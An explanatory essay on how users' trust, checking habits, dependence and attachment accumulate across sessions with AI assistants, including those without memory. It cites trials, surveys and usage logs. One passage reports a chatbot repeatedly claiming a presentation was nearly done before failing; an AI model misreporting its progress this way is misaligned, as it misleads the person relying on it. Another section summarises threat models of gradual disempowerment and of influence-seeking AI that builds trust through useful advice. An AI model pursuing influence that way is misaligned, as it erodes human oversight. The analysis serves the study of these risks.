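# How trust, dependence and habits build up in users of AI assistants that forget them

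## What stays with the user when an assistant forgets

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. An AI companion is a similar program that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant. Both run on large language models, which on their own retain nothing between conversations. People who talk to such a program every day, however, form expectations about how reliable it is and fall into habits. They sometimes also grow fond of it or stop practising a skill, and they bring all of this to the next conversation.

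A session is one conversation with an AI system. A forgetful system carries no information about a user from one session to the next. Human-held continuity is the set of effects of past sessions that persist in the user but not in the system. A carry-over is any one of these effects that is still present at a later session. It is an open question whether human-held continuity alone is enough for AI influence to accumulate.

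### A year with a forgetful assistant

A contracts manager at a building firm might consult a forgetful assistant every working day for a year, about 250 days. Each morning she opens a new session, pastes in a clause or a subcontractor's letter, asks what it commits the firm to, and closes the window once she has an answer. For simplicity, this example assumes that the provider keeps the same model all year, though real providers replace their models more often.

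On day 250 the model is the same as it was on day 1, because the 249 earlier sessions did not change it. If she pasted in the first letter again with the same question, the model would draw its reply from the same range of possible replies as it did then.

The user has changed in several ways. On day 1 she checked every answer against the contract, and now she checks only when the sum is large. Checking less is a sign of trust, meaning a user's expectation that she can act on the output. She also opens the assistant before the contract out of habit, without deciding to. She has not drafted a difficult letter from scratch since the spring and would be slower at it now. After about forty explanations that leaned that way, she thinks one common type of penalty clause is unfair, but she could not say where she got the opinion. She also has some feeling about the assistant, which she notices mainly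 when the service is down. An outage would also show whether she has become dependent, meaning that doing without the assistant is now difficult, painful or impossible for her.

The manager is fictional, and the evidence on how often and how much real users change is much better for some of these changes than for others. Not every change is a loss. If the assistant is usually right, it is sensible for her to check it less, and she may have learned a fair amount of contract law from it.

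The user also treats the assistant as the same one every morning. This repeated use is a standing relationship that she can keep up alone.

### Why a language model starts from nothing each time

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. To produce a reply, a computer runs the text of the conversation through the weights to get a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The conversation is held in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take as input at one time. Replying adds to this text but doesn't change the weights, so once the session ends and the software clears the window, nothing about that user remains in the model.

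Programmers call such a system stateless. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, list statelessness first among four traits that distinguish these systems from conventional software agents. Each question and its answer stand alone unless someone puts the earlier text back in. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each request for text as "independent and stateless" in its instructions to developers, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request.

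So even within one session, a chatbot rereads the conversation rather than remembering it. When the manager types her tenth message of the morning, the software sends the previous nine messages and their replies with it. Anthropic notes that developers can write the earlier replies by hand and present them as the model's own, which works because the model has no other record of the conversation. A test feature lets Anthropic's servers store a conversation so that developers don't have to resend it, but the stored copy expires five minutes after the last request.

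A memory feature is a product function that stores facts or summaries about a user and puts them into later sessions. It uses the same route. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of what models do with such stored notes, set it out in two lines. Write *M* for the set of notes about a user, *q* for what the user types, and *θ* for the weights. Then

*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

*y* ~ *f*<sub>θ</sub>( · | *p*)

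The software joins the notes and the question into one prompt, and the model samples a reply from the probabilities that its weights assign, given that prompt. The lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) write in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that a system that remembers you is "simply designed to read selected notes".

For a system that forgets, *M* is empty and the prompt is just *q*, which the manager writes. Because *θ* stays constant all year, only *q* can change. Apart from chance variation, any drift over the year in the answers she gets must come from changes in what she asks, how she words it and how much background she gives.

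Perrier and Bennett distinguish continuity, where an agent stays the same throughout one run, from persistence, where it stays the same across separate runs. They argue that any persistence a language model seems to have depends on how the user selects, summarises and re-enters earlier text. They also stress that the models are unstable, since the same question can get different answers and a small change of wording can produce a very different one. This is a strong reason to doubt that the manager is dealing with one lasting agent, but a weaker reason to think she will notice. Because a model's weights are constant, its policy (its way of responding) is constant too, and a familiar tone and layout every morning may be all that a standing relationship requires.

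### Products that remember

Few of the large consumer assistants of 2026 forget their users by default. ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of the feature, that version took notes only during a conversation and mostly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and writes notes without being asked. A more capable version followed on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported that day in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. By then OpenAI had cut the computing power needed to run the process for free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer them the feature.

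Google's Gemini took a similar path, offering recall of past chats to paying subscribers first. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. The setting was on by default when Google extended it to Canada. In November, Google began giving users a page where they can read and correct Gemini's notes (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists it as on by default for all personal plans. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the Muse agent acts on details that a person "only mentioned once".

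People still use these products without memory in some cases. ChatGPT has temporary chats, and Claude has incognito ones. Most company accounts with Claude that date from before 31 October 2026 start with memory off for each employee. If a Claude user switches memory off for a single chat, that chat doesn't use or add to Claude's notes, but it stays in the history, where a later session can find it by searching. Later sessions can't find incognito chats.

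Assistants that forget their users are a useful test case, although most people now use assistants with memory, because memory makes it harder to tell why someone's use changes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, the assistant gives a general checklist, and the user has to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it recommends one flash trigger that suits the camera and housing the user already owns. A user who then comes back more often may trust the assistant more, or may simply be getting better answers.

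Stored notes can also distort answers. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a set of notes about a user along with a question that called for a neutral reply. In the median model, the notes shifted the answer toward the user's existing beliefs in 97% of cases. In a separate set of questions, notes from an unrelated part of the user's life intruded on the answer in 53% of cases. The team had searched for combinations of notes and questions that provoke these failures, so the percentages describe hard cases, not everyday use. They still show that the notes themselves can affect answers. Whatever still grows from session to session without the notes comes from the user, and trials of chatbots with and without memory make this comparison with real users.

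### Where the past can sit

A session can leave traces in the records the person keeps and with the provider, as well as in the system's notes and in changes to the person.

Notes stored in the system are the easiest to see and remove. Claude's settings list them by topic, and a reset permanently deletes them all. But deleting a conversation in Claude does not delete the notes that came from it, and OpenAI warns that the same may be true of ChatGPT. People have no such list of what they took from an assistant, so the manager cannot look up the opinions she got from it and remove the ones she would rather not have.

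A user's records include the letters she drafted with the assistant's help, old transcripts, and any prompts or notes she pastes into a new session. They have an effect only when someone opens or re-enters them, but they can outlast the product. Anthropic lets users import their stored notes from another company's assistant and export them again, and Bloomberg says new subscribers can do the import by copying and pasting.

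The provider may keep much of what a user typed even when the assistant remembers none of it. OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations and memories to improve its models unless the user opts out, though it exempts temporary chats. It may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Training on past conversations can affect how the next model responds to the user. That model could have no stored notes about the contracts manager and still behave differently because of what she and millions of others typed the year before.

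### Persisting, accumulating and steering

Three claims about carry-overs are easy to run together: that effects persist, that they accumulate, and that something steers them.

An effect persists if some of it remains at the next session. It accumulates if it grows across sessions because more is added than fades. An effect can persist while accumulating very little. Suppose each session adds one unit of an effect and a fraction *d* of the total fades before the next. After *n* sessions the level is (1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>)/*d*, which approaches a ceiling of 1/*d*. If a tenth fades each time, the level is about 6.5 after ten sessions and just under the ceiling of 10 after fifty. If half fades each time, the ceiling is 2. At that rate, the manager's effect passes nine tenths of its ceiling by day 4 and barely grows over the remaining 246 days, though some of it persists from each session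 to the next.

Real carry-overs may not follow this rule. One serious mistake may wipe out months of trust. An effect may also compound, because it increases later use and so speeds its own growth. Each session then no longer adds a constant amount, and the ceiling may rise or disappear. In either case, the rate of fading matters as much as the size of the effect, and an experiment that tests people only once, straight after a conversation, cannot measure that rate.

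Steering means pushing a user's choices consistently toward one outcome, intentionally or not. Growth alone does not supply a direction. Once the manager has stopped checking, she will accept a wrong answer that favours the subcontractor as readily as one that favours her own firm, and if the errors don't consistently favour one side, she ends up worse informed but not steered. Steering can also happen without growth. An assistant that recommended the same supplier every morning would steer her orders even if it forgot each recommendation by lunch. In a forgetful system, that consistency has to come from something other than memory of the user.

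### Slow influence needs something that lasts

Users can keep the trust, dependence and habits they built up with an assistant even after they turn off its memory. This matters in practice because turning off memory is an obvious precaution for someone who worries about an assistant's influence over them.

Some AI safety research describes how people could lose control to AI gradually, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. That need weakens as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one function after another, including companionship. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, and firms with growing economic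 power can shape the rules and public opinion that might have restrained them. The researchers argue that all this can happen "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems.

In this story, most of what lasts between interactions is outside any single user, in budgets, laws and the way firms organise work, but some of it is in people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a cycle in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely. The manager's unpractised letter-writing is a small example. None of these steps requires an assistant that remembers its users.

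*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes failure in two parts. In the first, society gets steadily better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as reported satisfaction, but loses track of what the measures stood for. In the second, AI systems seek influence. Developers train models by searching through many policies and keeping those that perform well, and a policy that aimed at influence would perform well because doing so is a good way to obtain it. Christiano does not claim to know how often such policies would turn up. Early on, they would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless, for instance by giving sensible recommendations "in order to be more widely consulted for advice".

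A comment beneath the essay warns that its core argument is about selection rather than persuasion: systems that tend to increase their own power spread unless someone removes them. The warning is fair, but the early phase still depends on people coming back. Good advice today leads to more consultation tomorrow only if the credit for it lasts, and a forgetful system can't retain it. The person who took the advice would have to remember that it was good, or the provider would have to see its effect in usage figures when deciding which model to keep.

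## How good experiences lead people to check less

Much of the trust a user gains from an assistant's good advice lasts. The contracts manager can come to trust the assistant more and check it less, one answer at a time. When an answer seems right, she expects a little more of the next one and is less likely to check it against the contract. She mostly doesn't notice errors she isn't looking for, so the assistant's record looks better to her than it is, and her expectations rise again.

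Checking less after good experiences is partly ordinary learning. It becomes a problem when a user misses errors because she has stopped checking, since her trust can then grow even if the assistant hasn't improved.

### A simple model of trust

Suppose a user starts with no opinion of an assistant and keeps a tally. Her trust, meaning her estimate of the chance that the next answer is right, is then

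trust = (1 + successes seen) / (2 + answers seen)

A user can estimate the chance that the next answer will be good by adding 1 to the number of good answers so far and dividing by the total number of answers plus 2. This estimate is 1/2 before any answers, 2/3 after one good answer and 3/4 after two. The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as counting one imaginary good answer and one imaginary bad one, and they matter less as real answers accumulate. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, if the user starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely.

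If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the manager checks them all, she sees 90 successes, and her trust is 91/102, or 0.89, close to the true 0.90. If she checks only 20 at random, she finds 2 of the 10 errors on average. If she then counts the 80 unchecked answers as correct, she has 98 successes, and her trust is 99/102, or 0.97. She now expects about 3 errors in the next 100 answers when she should expect 10.

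Her trust becomes inflated when she counts unchecked answers as correct, which is easy to do when they have caused no trouble so far. Checking less does not inflate it by itself. If she tallied only the 20 answers she checked, her estimate would be 19/22, or 0.86, which is less precise but not too high.

People discover some errors even when they don't check. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) gives the example of an elderly person whose household robot reminds them of a medical appointment. They go without checking the calendar and learn on arrival that the doctor had moved it. If the manager discovered 4 of her 8 missed errors this way, her trust would be 95/102, or 0.93.

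Trust reinforces itself when it also determines how much a user checks. Suppose the share of answers she checks equals her doubt, 1 − trust, so she checks half at the start and a tenth once her trust reaches 0.9. She still counts unchecked answers as good. After 100 answers from an assistant that is wrong a tenth of the time, her trust averages about 0.985, and she checks about 3 answers in 200. With an assistant that is wrong half the time, her trust still averages 0.93. Under these assumptions, trust moves towards 1 for any assistant that is ever right, because she checks too rarely for errors to correct her estimate. Few people are that careless, and errors that become obvious without checking would slow the process.

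### What the model leaves out

The tally gives every answer the same weight. Guo and Yang use a more general version, in which a success adds an amount *w*<sup>s</sup> to one side of the tally and a failure adds *w*<sup>f</sup> to the other. If the system's reliability *r* stays constant and the user sees every result, trust settles at

*r w*<sup>s</sup> / (*r w*<sup>s</sup> + (1 − *r*) *w*<sup>f</sup>)

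They find that failures affect trust more than successes do for most people. In one of their illustrations, a failure has a weight of 50 and a success a weight of 20. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the trust of a user who checks every answer settles at 0.78. A user who checks a fifth of the answers and counts the rest as good notices failures in only 2% of them, and that user's trust settles at 0.95. A stronger reaction to failure lowers trust in both cases but widens the gap between them, because trust depends more on whether the user notices the failures.

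Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for about an hour and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants did not behave like Bayesians, and the researchers divided them into two groups, oscillators and disbelievers.

How people respond to an error also depends on its source. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found that managers made larger corrections after a poor forecast from an AI system than after an equally poor one from a traditional model.

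The order of events also makes no difference in the tally. Ten errors spread over the year lower the manager's trust as much as ten this week, though most people would be warier after the bad week. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) reviews laboratory work by Kahr and others in which people made a series of legal decisions with AI advice. The timing of the AI's errors affected how trust developed. De Jong also warns that most studies of AI-assisted decisions cover only a single session.

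Trust also differs by task, which a single number can't show. Of the 153 frequent chatbot users surveyed in Pyae's *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% said they always check factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people who ask an AI system about images, participants checked the system's reading of text less often than its descriptions or its answers about where things were. But they wanted a sighted person or a second AI tool to confirm its reading of medication labels and medical reports.

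Many people also start above one half. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trial of a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and makes them confirm its work at set points. After a short interaction, 22 of 63 participants already gave high ratings to their trust in its summaries without further checking. A trusting start matters less in the long run. If the manager begins with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure, her trust starts at 0.9. After the same 100 answers, it is 0.90 if she checks everything and 0.97 if she checks one in five, so by then her checking matters much more than her starting point.

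Experience can also make people check more. *Say It My Way* mentions earlier reports that users of visual assistants accept answers without checking at first, before they learn the common kinds of error. Experience is most likely to increase checking when errors follow a pattern users can recognise, and a model with a fixed policy may well repeat the same kinds of mistake.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

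By day 250 the manager probably isn't keeping a tally. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that fits her better.

Most philosophers treat trust as an attitude towards another agent. Annette Baier used an example to separate it from mere reliance. If you pass a colleague's door every day just before noon, she may come to use you as a signal that it is time to teach. If you don't appear one day, she can be disappointed but has no complaint, whereas she could feel betrayed if you had promised to knock. On Baier's view, only a person can betray us, so we can rely on objects but not trust them.

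Nguyen argues that we can also trust objects, in the sense of relying on them without thinking about whether they are reliable. Climbers trust a rope in this way, and most people trust the ground. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes still has to rely on the ground, but doesn't trust it, because they test each patch before stepping on it. One of Nguyen's examples is an online calendar, whose user goes to the events it lists without questioning it.

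This trust is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and survives interruptions. A person may question the rope one day and still trust it, as long as she is generally disposed not to question it. Nguyen thinks limited minds need such attitudes, because nobody can keep re-examining everything they depend on.

This attitude can last without the trusted thing doing anything to renew it, as a climber's trust in her rope does between climbs. The disposition is the climber's, and it lasts by default because questioning the rope takes effort. Not questioning it also makes her somewhat less likely to find a reason to stop trusting it. Some other accounts require more of the trusted party, such as Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to come through. A forgetful assistant has no record that the manager has ever counted on it, so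 it can't meet this condition from one session to the next. Nguyen's kind of trust has no such condition, so the manager can hold it towards a system that remembers nothing from earlier sessions.

A user who has stopped checking an assistant may carry her trust over to a model she has never tested. Climbers ask about a rope's age and history because even a good rope wears out. A model's weights don't wear out, but the provider can replace the model while keeping the same name and chat window.

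*Hinge trust* (2025), which draws on Wittgenstein, treats the most basic form of trust, including trust in objects, as a stance that comes before justified belief. If this is right, good experiences may matter less for starting trust than the loop implies, though they could still sustain it.

### Whether people who trust more check less

Pyae used a survey to test directly whether people who trust chatbots more check their answers less, and found no such link. Participants reported how much they generally trust a chatbot's answers and whether they double-check before acting on them. The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), which rules out a moderate or strong link. About two thirds said they double-check. Pyae concludes that, for frequent users, checking is a routine that can coexist with trust.

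This result is a reason for caution about the loop but doesn't refute it. The survey measured each attitude with only one question, and people may report more checking than they do. When Pyae removed five participants who had given every item the same rating, the correlation became −0.12, which is in the expected direction but still not statistically significant. The survey also compared different people at one moment, while the loop describes how one person changes over time. A careful user might check often and trust the assistant because the answers she checks keep turning out to be right. With enough users like her, the survey could miss a decline in each person's checking.

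*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which Liao and Sundar gave people a misleading assistant and either required them to verify its output or let them choose whether to. Under these conditions, people trusted the assistant less and found it less credible. This supports one half of the loop, in which checking a flawed assistant lowers trust in it. A user who checks less misses that correction.

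*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three surveys about how they solve problems. Their use of AI on difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while their confidence in verifying the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The paper interprets this as trust outpacing the ability to check, but it could also mean that participants had become more realistic about how hard the answers are to check.

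### Years with a planning system

Evidence from real work over long periods is scarce. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts could clearly point out its faults but had come to trust it anyway. This fits the idea that people can come to trust a system more without believing it is always right.

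Frequent attempts to improve the system made it less consistent and harder for the experts to understand and control. A forgetful assistant that behaves the same way every day gives users something stable to get used to, so its lack of memory may be less of an obstacle to trust than frequent updates.

To protect their colleagues' well-being, the experts also overrode system decisions that they knew were correct. They trusted the system's accuracy but had not handed the decision over to it. Because the study relies on interviews, it can't show how much less the experts check now than in their first month.

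### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Until August 2026 it asked for permission before each action unless the user switched these requests off. According to usage logs in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The rise was gradual, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that trust accumulates steadily.

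Other explanations could account for part of the rise. Asking for approval was the default, so some users may have eventually changed a setting they never liked. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the agent several times a day. These users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also loads information about a project at the start of a session, so it doesn't forget everything between sessions, and its work may improve as the project's files improve.

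Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in automatic approval alone therefore overstates the decline in oversight.

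It is less clear how much of the lost checking the interruptions replace. More than nine in ten turns still ran without an interruption, and it is impossible to tell from the logs whether anyone was watching. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which would need more intervention however much they trusted it.

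Users may not have checked the old approval requests very carefully either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of them. In a study that an outside firm ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on code and received one clearly dangerous command among the routine requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

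Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most such requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The decline fits the loop, since each harmless request makes the next one seem safer, but boredom would produce the same pattern. It also took place within a single session, so it isn't evidence that the effect carries over to later sessions. The early figure may be more informative. More than four in five testers approved the dangerous command before they had much time to build up trust, so some of them may not have been checking from the start.

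People check some decisions more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The manager might similarly stop checking how the assistant reads a clause but still decide for herself whether to dispute it. She would still be overseeing the assistant's work, but she wouldn't catch a misreading.

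### Whether trust is what keeps people coming back

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, argue that people's use of AI depends on how much more capable they feel with it, rather than on how much they trust it. In 2025 they used video diaries and long interviews at home or at work to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants often felt that AI had made them more capable, and this feeling seemed to outweigh even serious errors. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot.

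The researchers saw a surge of enthusiasm at the start, after which errors made little difference. They reject the older view that trust in a machine grows gradually with good performance and falls with failures. Pyae's data give the researchers some support, since 67% of that sample used a chatbot daily but only 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers.

This is a persuasive account of why people return, though the sample favours it. Everyone in the study was already a daily user, so it left out people who had given up after a bad error. The researchers acknowledge that they chose early adopters and that interviews can't establish causes.

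The argument is weaker against the loop, which concerns what people check. A medical student told the researchers that "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Yet when a chatbot invented a key figure in some investment advice, he noticed only after a long exchange. If trust shows in how little a person checks, he trusted the chatbot more than he thought. A salesman in the study said that an error was worth risking if it was unlikely and would do little harm. This is sensible, but it depends on estimating how often the chatbot is wrong, and a user who rarely checks will tend to underestimate that. Feeling more capable may therefore bring people back to a chatbot, but the number of errors they miss depends on how much misplaced trust they have in it.

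### When checking less is reasonable

Checking takes time, so a user with a good assistant should do less of it. Suppose a check takes £20 worth of the manager's time and always catches an error, and an error she misses costs the firm £500 on average. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 4%. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, each check saves £50 on average and she should keep going. If a better model cuts the rate to 2%, a check saves only £10 and she is right to stop. For a clause worth £50,000, a check is worth making even at an error rate of 0.2%, so it makes sense for her to keep checking the large sums.

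The loop does harm by distorting this calculation. After 100 answers with one in five checked, the manager in the earlier example believed that the error rate was about 3%. At that rate, a check saves about £15 but costs £20. The true rate was 10%, so she would stop checking too early, even though she reasoned correctly from the record as she saw it.

Checking less is easier to justify when there is evidence, beyond the user's own impression, that errors have fallen. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A model judged which tasks had succeeded, so the measure isn't perfect, but it doesn't depend on users noticing the failures. Such evidence is also easy to get in software, because people can run the code and see whether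 it works. Anthropic notes that checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort.

The manager has no automatic test for the assistant's reading of a contract, but she can check a random sample of its answers and count only those as evidence of its accuracy, provided she keeps the skill to recognise a bad answer. A small sample is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an assistant that is wrong 14% of the time would still pass twenty checks in a row about one time in twenty. She is also likely to miss rare errors. If she checks one answer in five, she has only a 20% chance of catching a mistake that occurs once a year. When the provider replaces the model, her sample describes a system she no longer uses, so she has good reason to check more for a while.

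## How attachment grows with and without machine memory

The contracts manager could rely on the assistant's reading of a penalty clause without feeling anything for the assistant. Attachment is an emotional bond, which researchers measure by asking how close people feel to a chatbot, how sad they are when conversations end and how much they want to go back. Users with similar trust in a chatbot can differ widely in attachment. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, an app marketed as a companion. The two groups trusted their chatbot's performance about equally, but Replika users reported far more love for theirs, 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.4 among ChatGPT users.

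Bonds between people usually depend on both sides remembering. If bonds with chatbots work the same way, people should bond much less with a chatbot that has no memory. Comparing users with memory on to users with it off is a poor test, because people who are already attached may be more likely to turn it on. In two large trials, researchers instead randomly chose which users' chatbots would receive notes about earlier conversations.

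### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days. In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. In the memory group, it received a running summary of the earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a description of the participant. The researchers had generated this description from a long questionnaire that everyone in the trial filled in beforehand.

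After each session, participants chose from seven pictures of two circles, one representing themselves and one the AI, the picture whose overlap best described the relationship. Psychologists often use this scale to measure closeness. Average closeness over the five days was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session (*d* = 0.19), and the researchers detected no difference between the groups in how fast it rose.

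Cohen's *d* expresses an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation used here measures how much one person's ratings vary from session to session, and was about 0.8 points. Ratings varied much more between people, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the total rise of 0.6 points between the first and last sessions was modest.

The control group is the baseline, so the middle column below gives the growth among people whose chatbot kept no memory. The last column gives the extra growth in the memory group. The scales differ from row to row.

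| Measure | Change per session without memory | Extra change per session with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Depth of the conversation | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Willingness to act on its advice | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Personal disclosures in the transcripts | +0.16 | +0.10 |

Only the extra disclosures were statistically significant. Ratings of the chatbot's competence also rose by 0.14 points per session, again with no detectable difference between the groups. On these estimates, about five sixths of the growth in closeness in the memory group would have happened without memory. All five estimates of memory's extra effect are positive, though, so memory may have a small real effect. The evidence is weak because the ratings come from the same people and are probably correlated.

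Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared growth to repeated exposure, but they randomised memory, not the number of sessions. The topics, in the order the paper lists them, also became more personal, from the ingredients of a healthy relationship to an old hurt and an upcoming difficult conversation. Some of the growth in depth, disclosure and even closeness may come from the topics. This doesn't weaken the comparison between groups, since they all discussed the same topics.

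### Disclosure, advice and other people

The researchers used an AI model to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts that participants disclosed in their messages. The count rose about 60% faster in the memory group. Participants' own ratings of how intimate or deep the conversations were did not differ between groups, so people in the memory group may have revealed more without noticing. The count was an exploratory measure, and the difference between the groups' averages over the whole week (3.34 compared with 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance.

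Participants became more willing to act on the chatbot's advice as the days went by, but the memory group started about a third of a point below the control group on a seven-point scale. Memory can't explain this gap, because the chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session. The likely cause is the instruction to personalise replies, which the chatbot had in the memory and survey groups from the first day. The control group's chatbot therefore differed from the memory group's in its instructions as well as its lack of memory.

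Those instructions also told the chatbot not to mention that it had a summary of past conversations, but people in the memory group still noticed that it tailored its replies to them. A product that openly uses its memory, for example by asking how a user's argument last week turned out, might have a stronger effect.

In a final task, participants listed uses for a paperclip with the help of AI suggestions. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing a loaf of bread. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible ones than the control group, so there was no sign that memory had made people less critical.

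After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. The control and memory groups had become less comfortable with human advisers, while the survey group's comfort with friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts feels more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a person. This doesn't explain the control group's result well, because a chatbot that recalls nothing doesn't imitate a continuing friendship either. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, five days of thinking about difficult relationships might also have had the same effect without one.

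Participants also came to find it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI (agreement rose by 0.74 points), have friendships with it (0.47), seek care from it (0.45) and seek advice from it (0.17). Memory did not strengthen any of these shifts, and the memory group ended slightly less accepting of seeking advice and care from AI than the control group. Because these views are about chatbots in general, users can carry them over to products they have never tried.

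### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Participants talked with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned half to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about UK policy. Independently of topic, half used a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while the other half used one that started every conversation afresh.

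The researchers also varied how warm the model was. While a language model computes a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Using thousands of paired replies, one warm and one cold, Kirk and colleagues found a list of numbers *v* that makes the warm reply more probable when added to the activations and the cold one more probable when subtracted. If *h* stands for the activations partway through the model, the altered model continues its computation from

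*h* + λ*v*

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the participant. With a positive λ, the model was more inclined to joke, to claim feelings and experiences of its own and to show an interest in the user. With a negative λ it was more formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

Instructions in ordinary language can also make a model warm, but users can often override those instructions. In simulated conversations, a request to change style barely affected the models that the researchers had altered. Warmth was therefore part of how these models behaved, whether or not they had notes about the user.

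### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler, for example, may keep playing while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. All these ratings ran from 0 to 100.

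In the first session, participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as the warm models became less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster with warmer models. Participants' feeling that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

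This pattern looks like wanting without liking, but most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Some of that rise may be a reaction to the end of the study rather than a sign of a bond that deepened steadily over four weeks.

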